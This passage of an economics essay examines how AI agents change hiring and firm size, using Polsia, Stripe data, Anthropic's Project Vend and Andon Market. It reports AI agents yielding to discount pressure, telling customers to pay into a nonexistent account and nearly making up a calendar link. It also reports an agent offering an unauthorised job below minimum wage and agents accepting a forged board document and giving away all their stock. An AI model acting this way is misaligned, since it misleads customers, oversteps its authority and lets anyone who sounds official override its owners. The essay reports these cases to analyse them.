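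Suppose the translator and some beginners can each take on one contract a week, and clients pay only for contracts translated correctly. Nobody knows how hard a contract is before starting it. A beginner can finish a share *w* of contracts without help, and the translator can finish a larger share *m*. A beginner who gets stuck asks the translator, who spends a fraction *h* of her week on each question, even if she can't answer it.

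With *n* beginners, the translator gets *n*(1 − *w*) questions a week, which take up *hn*(1 − *w*) of her week. She has no time left when this equals 1, so the number of beginners she can serve is

*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *w*))

With her help, each beginner finishes every contract that the translator could have finished, so the team finishes *nm* contracts. If they all worked alone, the beginners would finish *nw* and the translator *m*. The team therefore does better when *nm* > *nw* + *m*, or

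*n*(*m* − *w*) > *m*

Substituting the formula for *n* gives a limit on how long a question may take:

*h* < (*m* − *w*)/(*m*(1 − *w*))

If beginners can finish 60 per cent of contracts and the translator 90 per cent, the limit is 0.3/0.36, or about 0.83 of a week.

| Share of a week per question, *h* | Beginners served, *n* | Contracts finished as a team | Contracts finished separately |
|---|---|---|---|
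| 0.25 | 10 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.50 | 2.57 |

At *h* = 0.25 the translator stops translating, and ten beginners finish nine contracts a week between them. She no longer spends time on contracts that anybody could do, and the beginners don't have to spend years learning everything she knows. Demsetz's phrase for this is "Direction substitutes for education," which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) quote in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*.

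The team also grows when asking a question gets quicker, for example because e-mail replaces a visit to the expert's office. In the table, halving *h* from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the team. Coase thought the telephone could also make firms smaller, but that cannot happen in this model because it has no market for advice. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg use the model to explain why the gap between top and middle wages in America widened after the late 1980s, while wages in the bottom half became slightly more equal. They argue that better communication let experts help more people and made those people's own knowledge matter less. They also report that in US law firms, more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, as the model predicts.

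### The first hire and the tenth

In this model an expert either works alone or spends all her time answering other people's questions, which few owners with one employee do. But if the translator can divide her week between her own contracts and a beginner's questions, the same limit on *h* applies to a single hire. One beginner gets stuck on 0.4 contracts a week on average, and at *h* = 0.25 the questions take a tenth of the translator's week. She finishes 0.09 fewer contracts herself, and the beginner finishes 0.3 more, for a net gain of 0.21. With ten beginners the gain is ten times as large, which is the 2.1 in the table.

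At $1,000 a contract, the first beginner adds $210 a week. A beginner could earn $600 alone, so if the translator pays her that, the translator keeps the whole $210. If being an employer also costs $300 a week in payroll services, insurance and paperwork, regardless of the number of employees, the translator loses $90 a week with one beginner but gains $120 with two. A fixed cost like this can make the first hire worthwhile only for an owner who plans to hire more, which may partly explain why the growth-minded businesses in the Kauffman survey hired so much more often.

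The gain also depends on how much the beginner already knows. If she could finish 80 per cent of contracts alone, she would ask fewer questions, and the translator could help twenty people like her. But each of them would add only 0.055 contracts a week, or $55, and the limit on *h* would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. If she knew as much as the translator, she would have nothing to ask, and hiring her would bring no gain. In this model people work together because some know more than others, whereas Smith's pin-makers could gain from dividing the work even if they all started equally skilled.

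### AI agents that can work alone

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model. All the agents know the same amount, and in the main version each can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. An agent can take on a contract or answer questions about one. This allows five arrangements: a person alone, an agent alone, people who ask a person, agents who ask a person, and people who ask an agent. Agents never ask other agents, because the agent asked would know nothing more than the one asking.

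In the model, computing power is also assumed to be so abundant that some agents have to work alone. Competition then sets the rent for an agent at the value of what it produces alone. If agents can finish 60 per cent of contracts, an agent costs $600 a week, the same as a beginner. The translator can rent ten, answer their questions and keep $3,000 of the $9,000 clients pay. Ten beginners at $600 each would also leave her $3,000, but she would have to run a payroll, so even a small cost of being an employer would make her prefer the agents. With the agents, she has a team of eleven in the model's sense but is still a sole operator.

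Some people may still hire workers. Ide and Talamàs find that when AI knows about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable experts switch to supervising AI. The least knowledgeable workers then have to get help from people who know less than those experts. Some of these new helpers used to be workers. AI could therefore delay the translator's first hire but lead her former assistant to hire sooner, because beginners may now need the assistant's advice. The least knowledgeable workers are worse off in this case because AI competes with them and the help they get is worse.

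The results change if AI knows as much as the experts. Suppose an agent can finish 95 per cent of contracts. It costs $950 a week, but a beginner needs only a tenth of its time to answer her questions, so she pays $95. She finishes 95 per cent of her contracts and keeps $855 a week, compared with $600 when she worked without help. She has no reason to ask the translator, who knows less than the agent, so the translator has to go back to translating. Ide and Talamàs find that this kind of AI pushes some experts into routine work. They also find that it benefits the least knowledgeable people and the most knowledgeable, who can use the agents as capable workers.

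### AI that can only advise

In another version of the model, AI agents can answer questions but cannot take on contracts themselves, because the technology is not good enough or the law forbids it. An agent that cannot earn alone is cheaper to rent. If the rent fell almost to zero, the beginner would keep nearly $950 a week. Ide and Talamàs find that this kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them advice without competing for their work. Total output is lower than with agents that can work alone.

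AI agents that can work alone can replace the assistant whom the translator would have hired, so the translator may stay in business without employees. If the agents can only advise, they can replace the translator instead, and the assistant may prefer to set up on her own, also without employees.

Ide and Talamàs think that most AI applications fall between these two extremes. Their model would explain why studies of AI assistants often find the largest gains among the least skilled, while other studies find that AI helps skilled workers and replaces unskilled ones. They cite anecdotal evidence that people change roles. For example, junior analysts at investment banks see less of the senior partners when AI takes over tasks that used to involve the juniors.

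### Paying for answers

The model shows when an expert and a beginner gain by working together, but it doesn't show that one has to employ the other. Ide and Talamàs assume that all production takes place in firms, and count even a person working alone as a one-layer firm. The beginners could stay self-employed and pay the translator for each answer. At *h* = 0.25, a question takes her a quarter of a week, in which she would have earned $225. Since she can solve three quarters of the contracts on which beginners get stuck, an answer is worth $750 on average to the beginner who asks. Any fee between $225 and $750 leaves both better off. Eleven sole operators would then finish the same nine contracts. They would be a team in Becker and Murphy's sense, which need not be a firm.

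The limit on *h* is the point where these two amounts are equal. At 0.83 of a week per question, an answer costs the translator $750 of her own work, which is what it is worth to the beginner.

The model does not explain on its own why the translator would put the beginners on wages, but other theories can help. Ten beginners with four questions a week between them would have to agree on four fees, and Coase or Wernerfelt would expect a single wage to avoid much of that bargaining. *Real firms, transaction costs and firm development* (Dietrich, Krafft and McHardy, 2015) derives a threshold from costs of this kind, in which a small firm is viable only if its transactions are complex enough to justify the effort of organising them. A price list would be enough if beginners only asked for the English for a word, but a question that begins with a client's complaint and leads to a rewritten contract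 is harder to price in advance.

The model also leaves out shirking. A beginner on a fixed wage may ask for help with a contract that she could have finished herself, and the translator cannot easily tell. Ide and Talamàs assume that everybody can see exactly what everybody else knows, but a real employer learns this mostly after hiring. They also treat each person's knowledge as fixed. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, let people choose how much to learn. But a small employer has to worry that a beginner who learns from the answers may leave and take some of the clients with her.

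Perhaps the most important thing Ide and Talamàs leave out for a sole operator is limited demand. They assume there are always more contracts than people and agents can take on. A translator with only three days' work a week gains nothing by hiring, however quickly she can answer an employee's questions.

### First hires since 2023

The Census figures do not show whether AI has made people hire later or sooner. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) reports that the number of nonemployers grew by an average of 2.7 per cent a year from 2012 to 2023, against 1.1 per cent for businesses with employees. Most of that period came before AI could draft a usable contract. Growth was fastest just after the pandemic, at 4.9 per cent in 2021 and 4.7 per cent in 2022, and slowed to 2.1 per cent in 2023. Taxi and limousine services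 accounted for about a fifth of the increase in 2023, and AI replacing assistants is unlikely to be the reason those drivers work alone.

The Census Bureau released its 2024 figures in September 2026, but the annual number of nonemployers cannot show whether fewer owners are making a first hire, because it also rises when more businesses open or fewer close. A better test would apply Fairlie and Miranda's method to businesses started in 2024 or 2025, and compare translators or bookkeepers, whose assistants AI might replace, with plumbers or roofers. If owners still do most of their hiring in the first year, this test would produce results soon.

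Such a study would still not show how businesses that never hire arrange their work, because the statistics come from tax records, which do not include that information. A translator who supervises ten AI agents and one who works without AI each count as one business with no employees.

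## A one-person company with AI agents: where the divided work has gone

Ben Broca started the company Polsia by himself in December 2025. By the end of July 2026 he had 10,000 paying customers and was on track to take in $10 million that year, but he had not hired anyone. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, part of which appears in The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee*.

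Polsia sells AI agents that build and run other people's businesses. A customer describes an idea, and the agents make a website, fix its bugs, deal with the public and buy advertising. In *The one-person unicorn*, Broca told Garfinkle (2026) that the agents work every night and then email the customer a report on what they did and plan to do next. He runs Polsia itself with the same system.

The most detailed account of how the work is divided is *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, by the newsletter writer henrythe9th. He asked Broca for an interview, and Broca sent him to Polsia's AI agent, which gave most of the answers. The table below therefore relies largely on the company's description of itself.

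| Function | AI agents | Broca | Outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write, test and release routine fixes | Builds new features with AI and settles unclear cases | Anthropic and OpenAI supply coding models; GitHub stores customers' code |
| Customer support | Answer emails and requests | Corrects the agents' instructions | AI companies supply the models |
| Refunds | Grant them when something goes wrong | No routine part | Payment companies move the money |
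| Payments | Sign up new subscribers | No routine part | Stripe processes payments to customers' businesses |
| Hosting | Put new code on the servers | No routine part | An infrastructure company runs the servers |
| Advertising | Make the ads, choose the audience and track results | Designed the system | Meta shows the ads |
| Legal work | None reported | Instructs the lawyers | A law firm acts as general counsel |
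| Strategy | None reported | Decides | None reported |

Suppose a sign-up page stops working. One agent judges how urgent the problem is and passes it to a second, which writes a fix. A third tests the fix and a fourth releases it. Each agent hands a structured report to the next. Broca hears about the bug only if it is unclear whether the fix is ready for release.

He takes more care with billing and logins. He asks Anthropic's Claude to propose a fix, shows the whole conversation to OpenAI's Codex, and takes its criticisms back to Claude, because he finds Codex spots problems but also overcomplicates things. He no longer reads the code himself. He still decides things like whether to sell to businesses instead of consumers. He has found that he is now the system's bottleneck, and would like it to improve itself without him.

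Broca calls his outside suppliers a "virtual team" and says, "They don't have to be full-time employees." He expects them to work hard for him because they earn more if Polsia grows. He pays about $800 a month for his own AI subscriptions, which does not cover the agents that work for customers. According to Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), a partly AI-compiled Chinese digest of the Wall Street Journal report, Broca at first paid for Claude by usage and lost money on many customers. He then switched to Chinese models that are free to download, though somebody still has to pay for the computers that run them.

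Other people may also be involved. An anonymous critic writing as not-chatgpt5 claims in *Polsia raised $30M* that Polsia's published code includes software that lets several human reviewers grade the agents' work. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and the software would not show how many reviewers there were or who paid them. If the claim is right, people do some of the checking that the table assigns to agents.

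### One person and $10 million

Some accounts list one employee at Polsia and others list none, depending on whether they count Broca. If Polsia is a corporation and pays him a wage, the Census Bureau would not classify it as a nonemployer business.

Polsia is also not a one-person company in the sense that Geoffrey Lee's nearly was. Broca has raised $30 million from investors, according to Sina Finance, so other people presumably own part of the company or have a right to shares in it. One investor, Tony Conrad of the venture capital firm True Ventures, has promoted Polsia as proof that a one-person company "is no longer a metaphor" (Conrad, in *Polsia*), and his firm gains if other people believe this.

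The revenue figures do not all measure the same thing. A subscription costs $50 a month, so 10,000 customers would bring in $6 million a year. Polsia also takes 20 per cent of its customers' sales, and those sales would have to total $20 million a year for that share to supply the other $4 million. Polsia has other charges, such as $19 for an hour of uninterrupted work by an agent, but it is unclear how much they bring in.

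In the spring, Polsia's agent put the company's annual revenue at $6.3 million but described this as money flowing through the businesses on the platform, which could include customers' money. not-chatgpt5 says that a later figure of $9.7 million was one month's cash flow multiplied by twelve, and that about a fifth of it was customers' spending on advertising. When Garfinkle told Broca that she distrusts AI start-ups' revenue claims in general, he replied that customers were using the product heavily.

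Multiplying one month by twelve also assumes that customers stay. The agent reported that 85 per cent remained in the second month, whereas the critic calculates that 48 per cent of paying customers leave every month. Of 10,000 customers, about 1,400 would remain after a year if 15 per cent left every month, and about four if 48 per cent did. A good month is therefore a poor guide to the year. Neither figure is a forecast, though, because the customers who stay longest are usually the least likely to leave, and new ones keep arriving.

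Medvi, an American telehealth company that press reports in 2026 described as nearly a one-person business, has to get most of its medical, pharmacy and delivery work from other companies. American law normally reserves prescribing and dispensing for licensed professionals, and in any case one or two people could not assess thousands of patients, dispense their medicine and deliver it. The size of Medvi's payroll is therefore a poor measure of how many people work on an order.

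### How many businesses are like this

The payments company Stripe has published the most widely quoted figures on successful sole operators. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports that the number earning more than $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the numbers earning more than $5 million and $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe does not attribute all of this growth to AI.

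Large one-person businesses are still rare, with fewer than a thousand American nonemployers taking in more than $5 million a year. Stripe economists Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) also explain in *The age of the solopreneur* why older official counts are a poor guide. Until 2022 the Census Bureau assumed that businesses above certain revenue thresholds must have employees, and reclassified them as employers even if their owners reported working alone. When the Bureau raised these thresholds, the number of high-earning nonemployers jumped. Some of the apparent rise in large one-person businesses therefore comes from a change in how the Bureau counts them.

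Tedeschi and colleagues offer other evidence that the change is real. Applications to start a business in the United States have accelerated since late 2024, while applications from businesses that seem likely to hire have stayed fairly stable. New businesses on Stripe are also growing faster. Those that joined in 2025 were about 30 per cent more likely to reach $1 million in total revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023. But this figure includes businesses with staff, because Stripe cannot tell at sign-up which businesses have them.

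Stripe has a financial interest in this story, since it earns fees from these businesses and each of Polsia's customers gets a Stripe account. It has also told its investors that "the singularity" has begun (Primack and Lawler, 2026, *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*). But Wink (2026) reports in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* that although solo business filings have doubled since 2019, the number of full-time business owners has not grown and fewer owners plan to hire. Many of the new businesses are probably sidelines.

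The other people in Sina Finance's digest had mixed results. Troy Johnston in Florida runs an app that helps people use their credit-card benefits and makes about $3,000 a month. He worries that AI makes it just as easy for others to copy him. Samir Ahmad left Verizon after nearly twenty years to start a coaching business with AI's help. It failed within months, and he now works for a utility company.

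Even one company's staff can be hard to count. Claire Vo's software for product managers has more than 100,000 users, and International Business Times describes her as the company's only full-time human employee. She works with nine AI agents, including one that answers sales enquiries and another that manages her calendar. But the Chinese digest says she recruited engineering help after nine months alone. These accounts could both be true if the engineers were part-time, were contractors or had left. Vo thinks people exaggerate what AI did for her and underrate her effort, contacts and reputation in the industry.

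Local governments in China have also encouraged one-person companies, but Sina Finance found no verifiable data on how many there are or how large they have become. CNA's *Doing more with fewer people* (2026) describes networks forming around Chinese solo entrepreneurs. If the members buy from one another, such a network could resemble the Birmingham gun trade.

### Work that moves to the market

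One explanation for Polsia is that AI has made it cheaper to buy services than to employ people. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, because agents can search for sellers, communicate with them and help enforce contracts. By Coase's argument, firms should then shrink unless employing people also becomes cheaper. Broca's law firm and Medvi's pharmacies fit this explanation well.

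Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to cause new problems, including congestion and prices that are harder to compare. Polsia shows how congestion could arise. Its agents send sales emails for its customers' businesses. When one agent found that emojis in the subject line brought more replies, it saved the finding in a shared file for the others to use. This helps each business, but if everyone's inbox fills up with such emails, a good supplier may become harder to find. Agents can also make mistakes when they deal with outsiders. When a senior person at Stripe proposed a partnership with Polsia, an agent started to arrange the meeting and nearly made up a calendar link, but Broca noticed in time.

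Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, take the market reading further. They imagine a customer who tells a single interface what she wants. The work then goes through a shared technical standard to specialist agents owned by many competing businesses. Some control remains, but mostly through standard contracts and automatic checks rather than managers.

The argument depends on how the work of coordination grows as suppliers are added. Without a shared standard, every pair of suppliers may need its own connection, so *n* suppliers would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. Twenty suppliers would need 190, and a twenty-first would add twenty more. With a shared standard, each supplier connects once, so twenty suppliers need twenty connections and a twenty-first adds one.

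Somebody also has to check the work. Klein and Wieczorek give the cost of checking a task that involves *k* suppliers as

*bk*^γ + *dqk*²

The first part is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. If γ is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers, because the same tests can be reused. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results agree, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose results have to agree. The constants *b* and *d* set how expensive each kind of checking is. Suppose both equal 1 and γ is 0.5.

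| Suppliers in the task | Cost if no results have to agree (*q* = 0) | Cost if half the suppliers' results have to agree (*q* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 132 |

With four times as many suppliers, checking costs twice as much in the first case and thirteen times as much in the second. If one supplier wrote an advertisement and another designed a website, small mismatches would hardly matter. But the record of a subscription, the refund and the bank payment must agree to the cent. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their arrangement to work where agents mostly read information or can undo their mistakes, and to fail for things like core financial ledgers.

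They give a second reason to buy work from specialists. In fields such as medicine and software, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. But they accept that AI could also make firms larger by making it cheaper to monitor and inform the people in them. Their evidence so far is anecdotal, and they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of system.

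### An organisation inside the business

The market reading does not describe Polsia's coding very well. The company that rents Broca an AI model owes him only access to it, whereas a contractor would owe him a finished bug fix. If a fix doesn't work, Polsia has to try again at its own expense. Polsia also decides which agent does what and in which order.

On the second reading, the agents form an organisation inside the business. Polsia's system solves three of Puranam and colleagues' four problems by breaking a repair into steps, allocating them to agents and passing on the information each agent needs. The fourth, motivation, does not seem to arise. Agents also help change how the work is done. When a customer asks for something that Polsia cannot do, one agent records the request and another ranks it by how often customers have asked for it. The agent that sends sales emails had been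 guessing people's addresses and getting them wrong, so it asked for access to a database of addresses, and Broca provided it.

AI could therefore also move work from the market into the business. A sole operator who used to pay a freelancer to design her website may now have her agents do it. henrythe9th reports that many of Polsia's customers already had a business and use the agents for work that operations staff and virtual assistants used to do.

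For those customers, however, Polsia is an outside supplier. When its agents repair a customer's website, Polsia divides the work internally, but the customer buys the repair on the market. Whether the repair counts as internal work or a market purchase depends on whose business we are asking about.

Low headcounts don't show whether these businesses generally buy more services or have agents do more of the work inside. Sina Finance mentions a Harvard Business School study of 50,000 start-ups, which found that those focused on AI often had 25 per cent fewer employees than traditional ones. Either explanation could account for that difference. It would be more useful to know how much these businesses spend on finished services, such as legal advice, and how much on models and computing. According to not-chatgpt5, Polsia spends 57 per cent of its subscription income on computing. If that unconfirmed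 figure is right, Polsia spends heavily on machines to do the work inside the business.

### A second judgment

The software consultant Stephan Schwab rejects the second reading. In *Die Ein-Personen-KI-Firma ist eine Gierfantasie* ("The one-person AI company is a greed fantasy", Caimito Agile Life, 2026), he argues that a group of agents only looks like an organisation, because one person has chosen the goal, evidence, permissions and measure of success. He accepts that an agent told to criticise another's work can catch errors, but says the agents may all have the same incomplete documents and can end up debating three solutions to the wrong problem.

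A colleague, by contrast, may remember the customer who almost left when the company tried the same thing three years ago. She also has a reason to object to a bad plan if she will be on call when it fails. An agent has no career or reputation to lose. Schwab sells training and support to software teams, so he has an interest in companies keeping those teams, but this does not make his argument wrong.

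Broca sees the same independence as a drawback. He ran an earlier company with a close friend, and the two of them had to agree on every decision. After two years the company had lost momentum, and he decided to work alone next time.

The agents may still be an organisation despite this objection. Puranam and colleagues require members' efforts to contribute to a common goal, but they don't require members to challenge that goal. An owner whose employees are too frightened to disagree with him also gets no second judgment, yet he still has an organisation, though possibly a bad one. Someone could instead exclude the agents using Hodgson's requirement of two or more people, which would rule them out even if their judgment were excellent.

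The best argument that such a business can be run well is that it can buy independent judgment where it needs it. Broca's lawyers have their own experience and a professional reputation to protect. His investors have money at stake, so they have reason to object if he is about to waste it. Even his habit of showing Claude's work to Codex may help, since different companies trained the two models and they may not make all the same mistakes.

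Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, help explain where this reply works. They write about companies that sell AI for fields such as law and accounting, and one of them works for an AI company. They argue that such a company can often let someone else's agent deal with the user, but often has to keep responsibility for the result. It can safely hand over a task if the work is easy to check and responsibility for it can be transferred. A bug fix comes fairly close, because a test can show whether the page works again. A tax opinion does not, because even if agents prepare it, the client is paying for a licensed accountant to sign it.

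They also warn of "rule debt", the later cost of maintaining and defending rules that a business has moved out of its formal systems and into instructions for AI. Suppose Polsia's refund policy exists only as a paragraph in an agent's instructions, and Broca changes the paragraph several times. If a customer complains a year later that the agent refused her a refund, he may struggle to tell which version applied and why the agent refused.

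However, paid advisers such as lawyers mostly answer the questions that Broca thinks to ask. An employee who handled refunds all day might notice that customers keep leaving for the same reason, and tell him without being asked. An agent could look for such patterns too, and some of Polsia's agents do ask for things they need. But an agent loses nothing if it misses the pattern and the company fails, whereas the investors lose their money and Broca loses his business.

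## Shops run by AI: Project Vend and Andon Market

Broca still decides what Polsia sells and to whom. In 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent make those decisions for a much smaller business, a snack shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built the system and kept the shelves stocked. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened its own shop on a San Francisco street. An AI agent hires the shop's workers and tells them what to do.

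### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The first phase lasted about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small fridge, stackable baskets and an iPad for paying. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius's instructions said that it owned a vending machine, had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

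People did all the physical work. Andon Labs employees restocked and inspected the machine for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.

The shop lost money. Claudius could have bought six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, online for $15, but when a customer offered $100 for them, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The biggest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke and others then wanted too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid.

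Claudius also gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. One employee pointed out that 99 per cent of customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount. A discount of that size turns any profit margin below 25 per cent into a loss. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that the model gave in so easily because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. Like the robot trained to save its battery, Claudius was pursuing something other than its owner's profit, and this affected the shop's takings in the same way as an idle shopkeeper letting his friends take goods for free.

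### An AI chief executive

A second write-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It also gave Claudius two AI colleagues. Seymour Cash became chief executive, and Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise.

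Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it on a Slack channel for the agents. In one message, Seymour Cash ruled that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50 per cent. In the same message, it miscalculated the gap between sales of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

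After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the shop gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled, and credits to spend in the shop doubled. The change could easily have left the shop worse off, because a refund costs it the full price of an item and a discount only part of it.

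| Concession | Cost of each | Number a week before | Number a week after | Weekly cost before | Weekly cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | $2 | 50 | 10 | $100 | $20 |
| Free item | $10 | 4 | 2 | $40 | $20 |
| Refund | $10 | 5 | 15 | $50 | $150 |
| Store credit | $10 | 5 | 10 | $50 | $100 |
| Total | | | | $240 | $290 |

In this example, the shop gives away $50 a week more than it did without a chief executive. If it had started with only one refund and one credit a week, the total would have fallen from $160 to $90. Anthropic reports the proportions but not the starting numbers. It thinks the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Seymour Cash.

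The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night, and the conversation drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped most of this. The bigger problem was that Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, much as Schwab would have predicted. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, Seymour Cash kept none of the profit. A share would hardly have made it stricter, because its training, like Claudius's, inclined it to please whoever was asking.

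Clothius was a better addition. Much of its merchandise made a decent profit, and it even sold some tungsten cubes for more than they cost. Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles helped, because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. This is only modest evidence for dividing work among agents, because Clothius's advantage seems to have come mostly from its equipment, not from the years of practice that made Smith's nail-makers faster. Clothius had special software for placing images on products, and the cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and stopped paying others to engrave them.

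### Checklists and better tools

Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure in Claudius's second-phase instructions, which required it to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before answering requests for new products. In the first phase, it had answered with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Prices rose and waits grew longer in the second phase, but the quotes were now realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because procedures preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

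Other changes helped. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Claudius could keep records of its customers, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before it placed an order. Its customers, Anthropic's staff, also grew tired of pressing for bargains.

These changes happened over the same few months, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A better test would have compared two machines with the same model, tools and prices, only one of which had a chief executive. Still, a checklist or a cost column would have helped Claudius even if it had kept working alone, and most of the other changes Anthropic credits did not require a second agent either.

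Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic shows the results in charts, but in the text it does not give a total or mention rent or the cost of running the models. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, the best models became able to run a vending machine profitably at the end of 2025. Models had improved quickly. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the same business, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had once decided that its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

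### Orders from anyone who sounded official

The agents still showed poor judgment when people tried to fool them or proposed something unusual. An engineer suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash was ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, until another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them $10 an hour to act as a security guard. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

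Staff also voted on a name for the chief executive. One of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. After someone proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the chief executive with electing one and announced that Mihir now had the job. The experimenters had to return control to Seymour Cash.

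Anthropic later lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One trick was an official-looking, AI-generated document stating that the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it.

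Hodgson requires an organisation to have a principle for deciding who is in charge. Project Vend had one, but its agents could not apply it reliably. A new shop assistant might also believe a forged memo, but she would probably check with her boss before giving everything away.

### Luna hires its staff

By early 2026 Andon Labs thought vending machines were too easy for the best models, according to its launch post as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco, and put Luna, an agent that also runs on Claude, in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit.

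According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna also had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. Then it advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire.

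Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires spoke to a part-timer, one of three people Luna had hired. Andon Labs is the legal employer and promises guaranteed pay, "fair wages" and full legal protection. Fortune adds that Luna, like the agents in Project Vend, works with other agents. In Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. The main difference from Project Vend is that Luna also manages people, so Andon Market is an AI-run firm but is far from a firm without human workers.

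Luna deals with suppliers and tracks deliveries, while the staff greet customers and stock the shelves. This division of labour does not always save work. An SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, wanted to buy an Olipop soda from Felix, the clerk in front of him. Felix was not allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to order from Luna by telephone. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

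Felix told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna asks him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request because nobody would be watching the shop floor. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up a stray coaster that is really the cover of an electrical floor socket. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. The part-timer told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Other workers took it worse, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes the words "nauseating and disgusting".

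Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook after the cameras showed an employee using a smartphone during a quiet spell. Moneywise reports that Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, found this "dystopian".

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an AI boss had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory, and kept excusing the worker for weeks.

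Andon Labs then asked Luna to compare the attendance records with the policy. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs says its staff step in only when Luna decides something illegal or unethical, but here they raised the matter, guided Luna's answer and dismissed the employee. Depending on the guidance, they may also have made much of the decision.

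Luna seems to have more freedom in everyday matters. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted in its name during Andon Market's second week, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day and to consult "the Board" mainly about broken tools or strategy. Its examples of decisions nobody approved beforehand include orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff schedule. The post gives these examples instead of the logs a sceptic had requested, which would have separated the AI's decisions from those of humans. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly since the SFGate reporter had the impression that people still had to rubber-stamp everything. Luna could plausibly order tinned fish without approval, though, because a mistake would cost little.

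### What the shop costs to run

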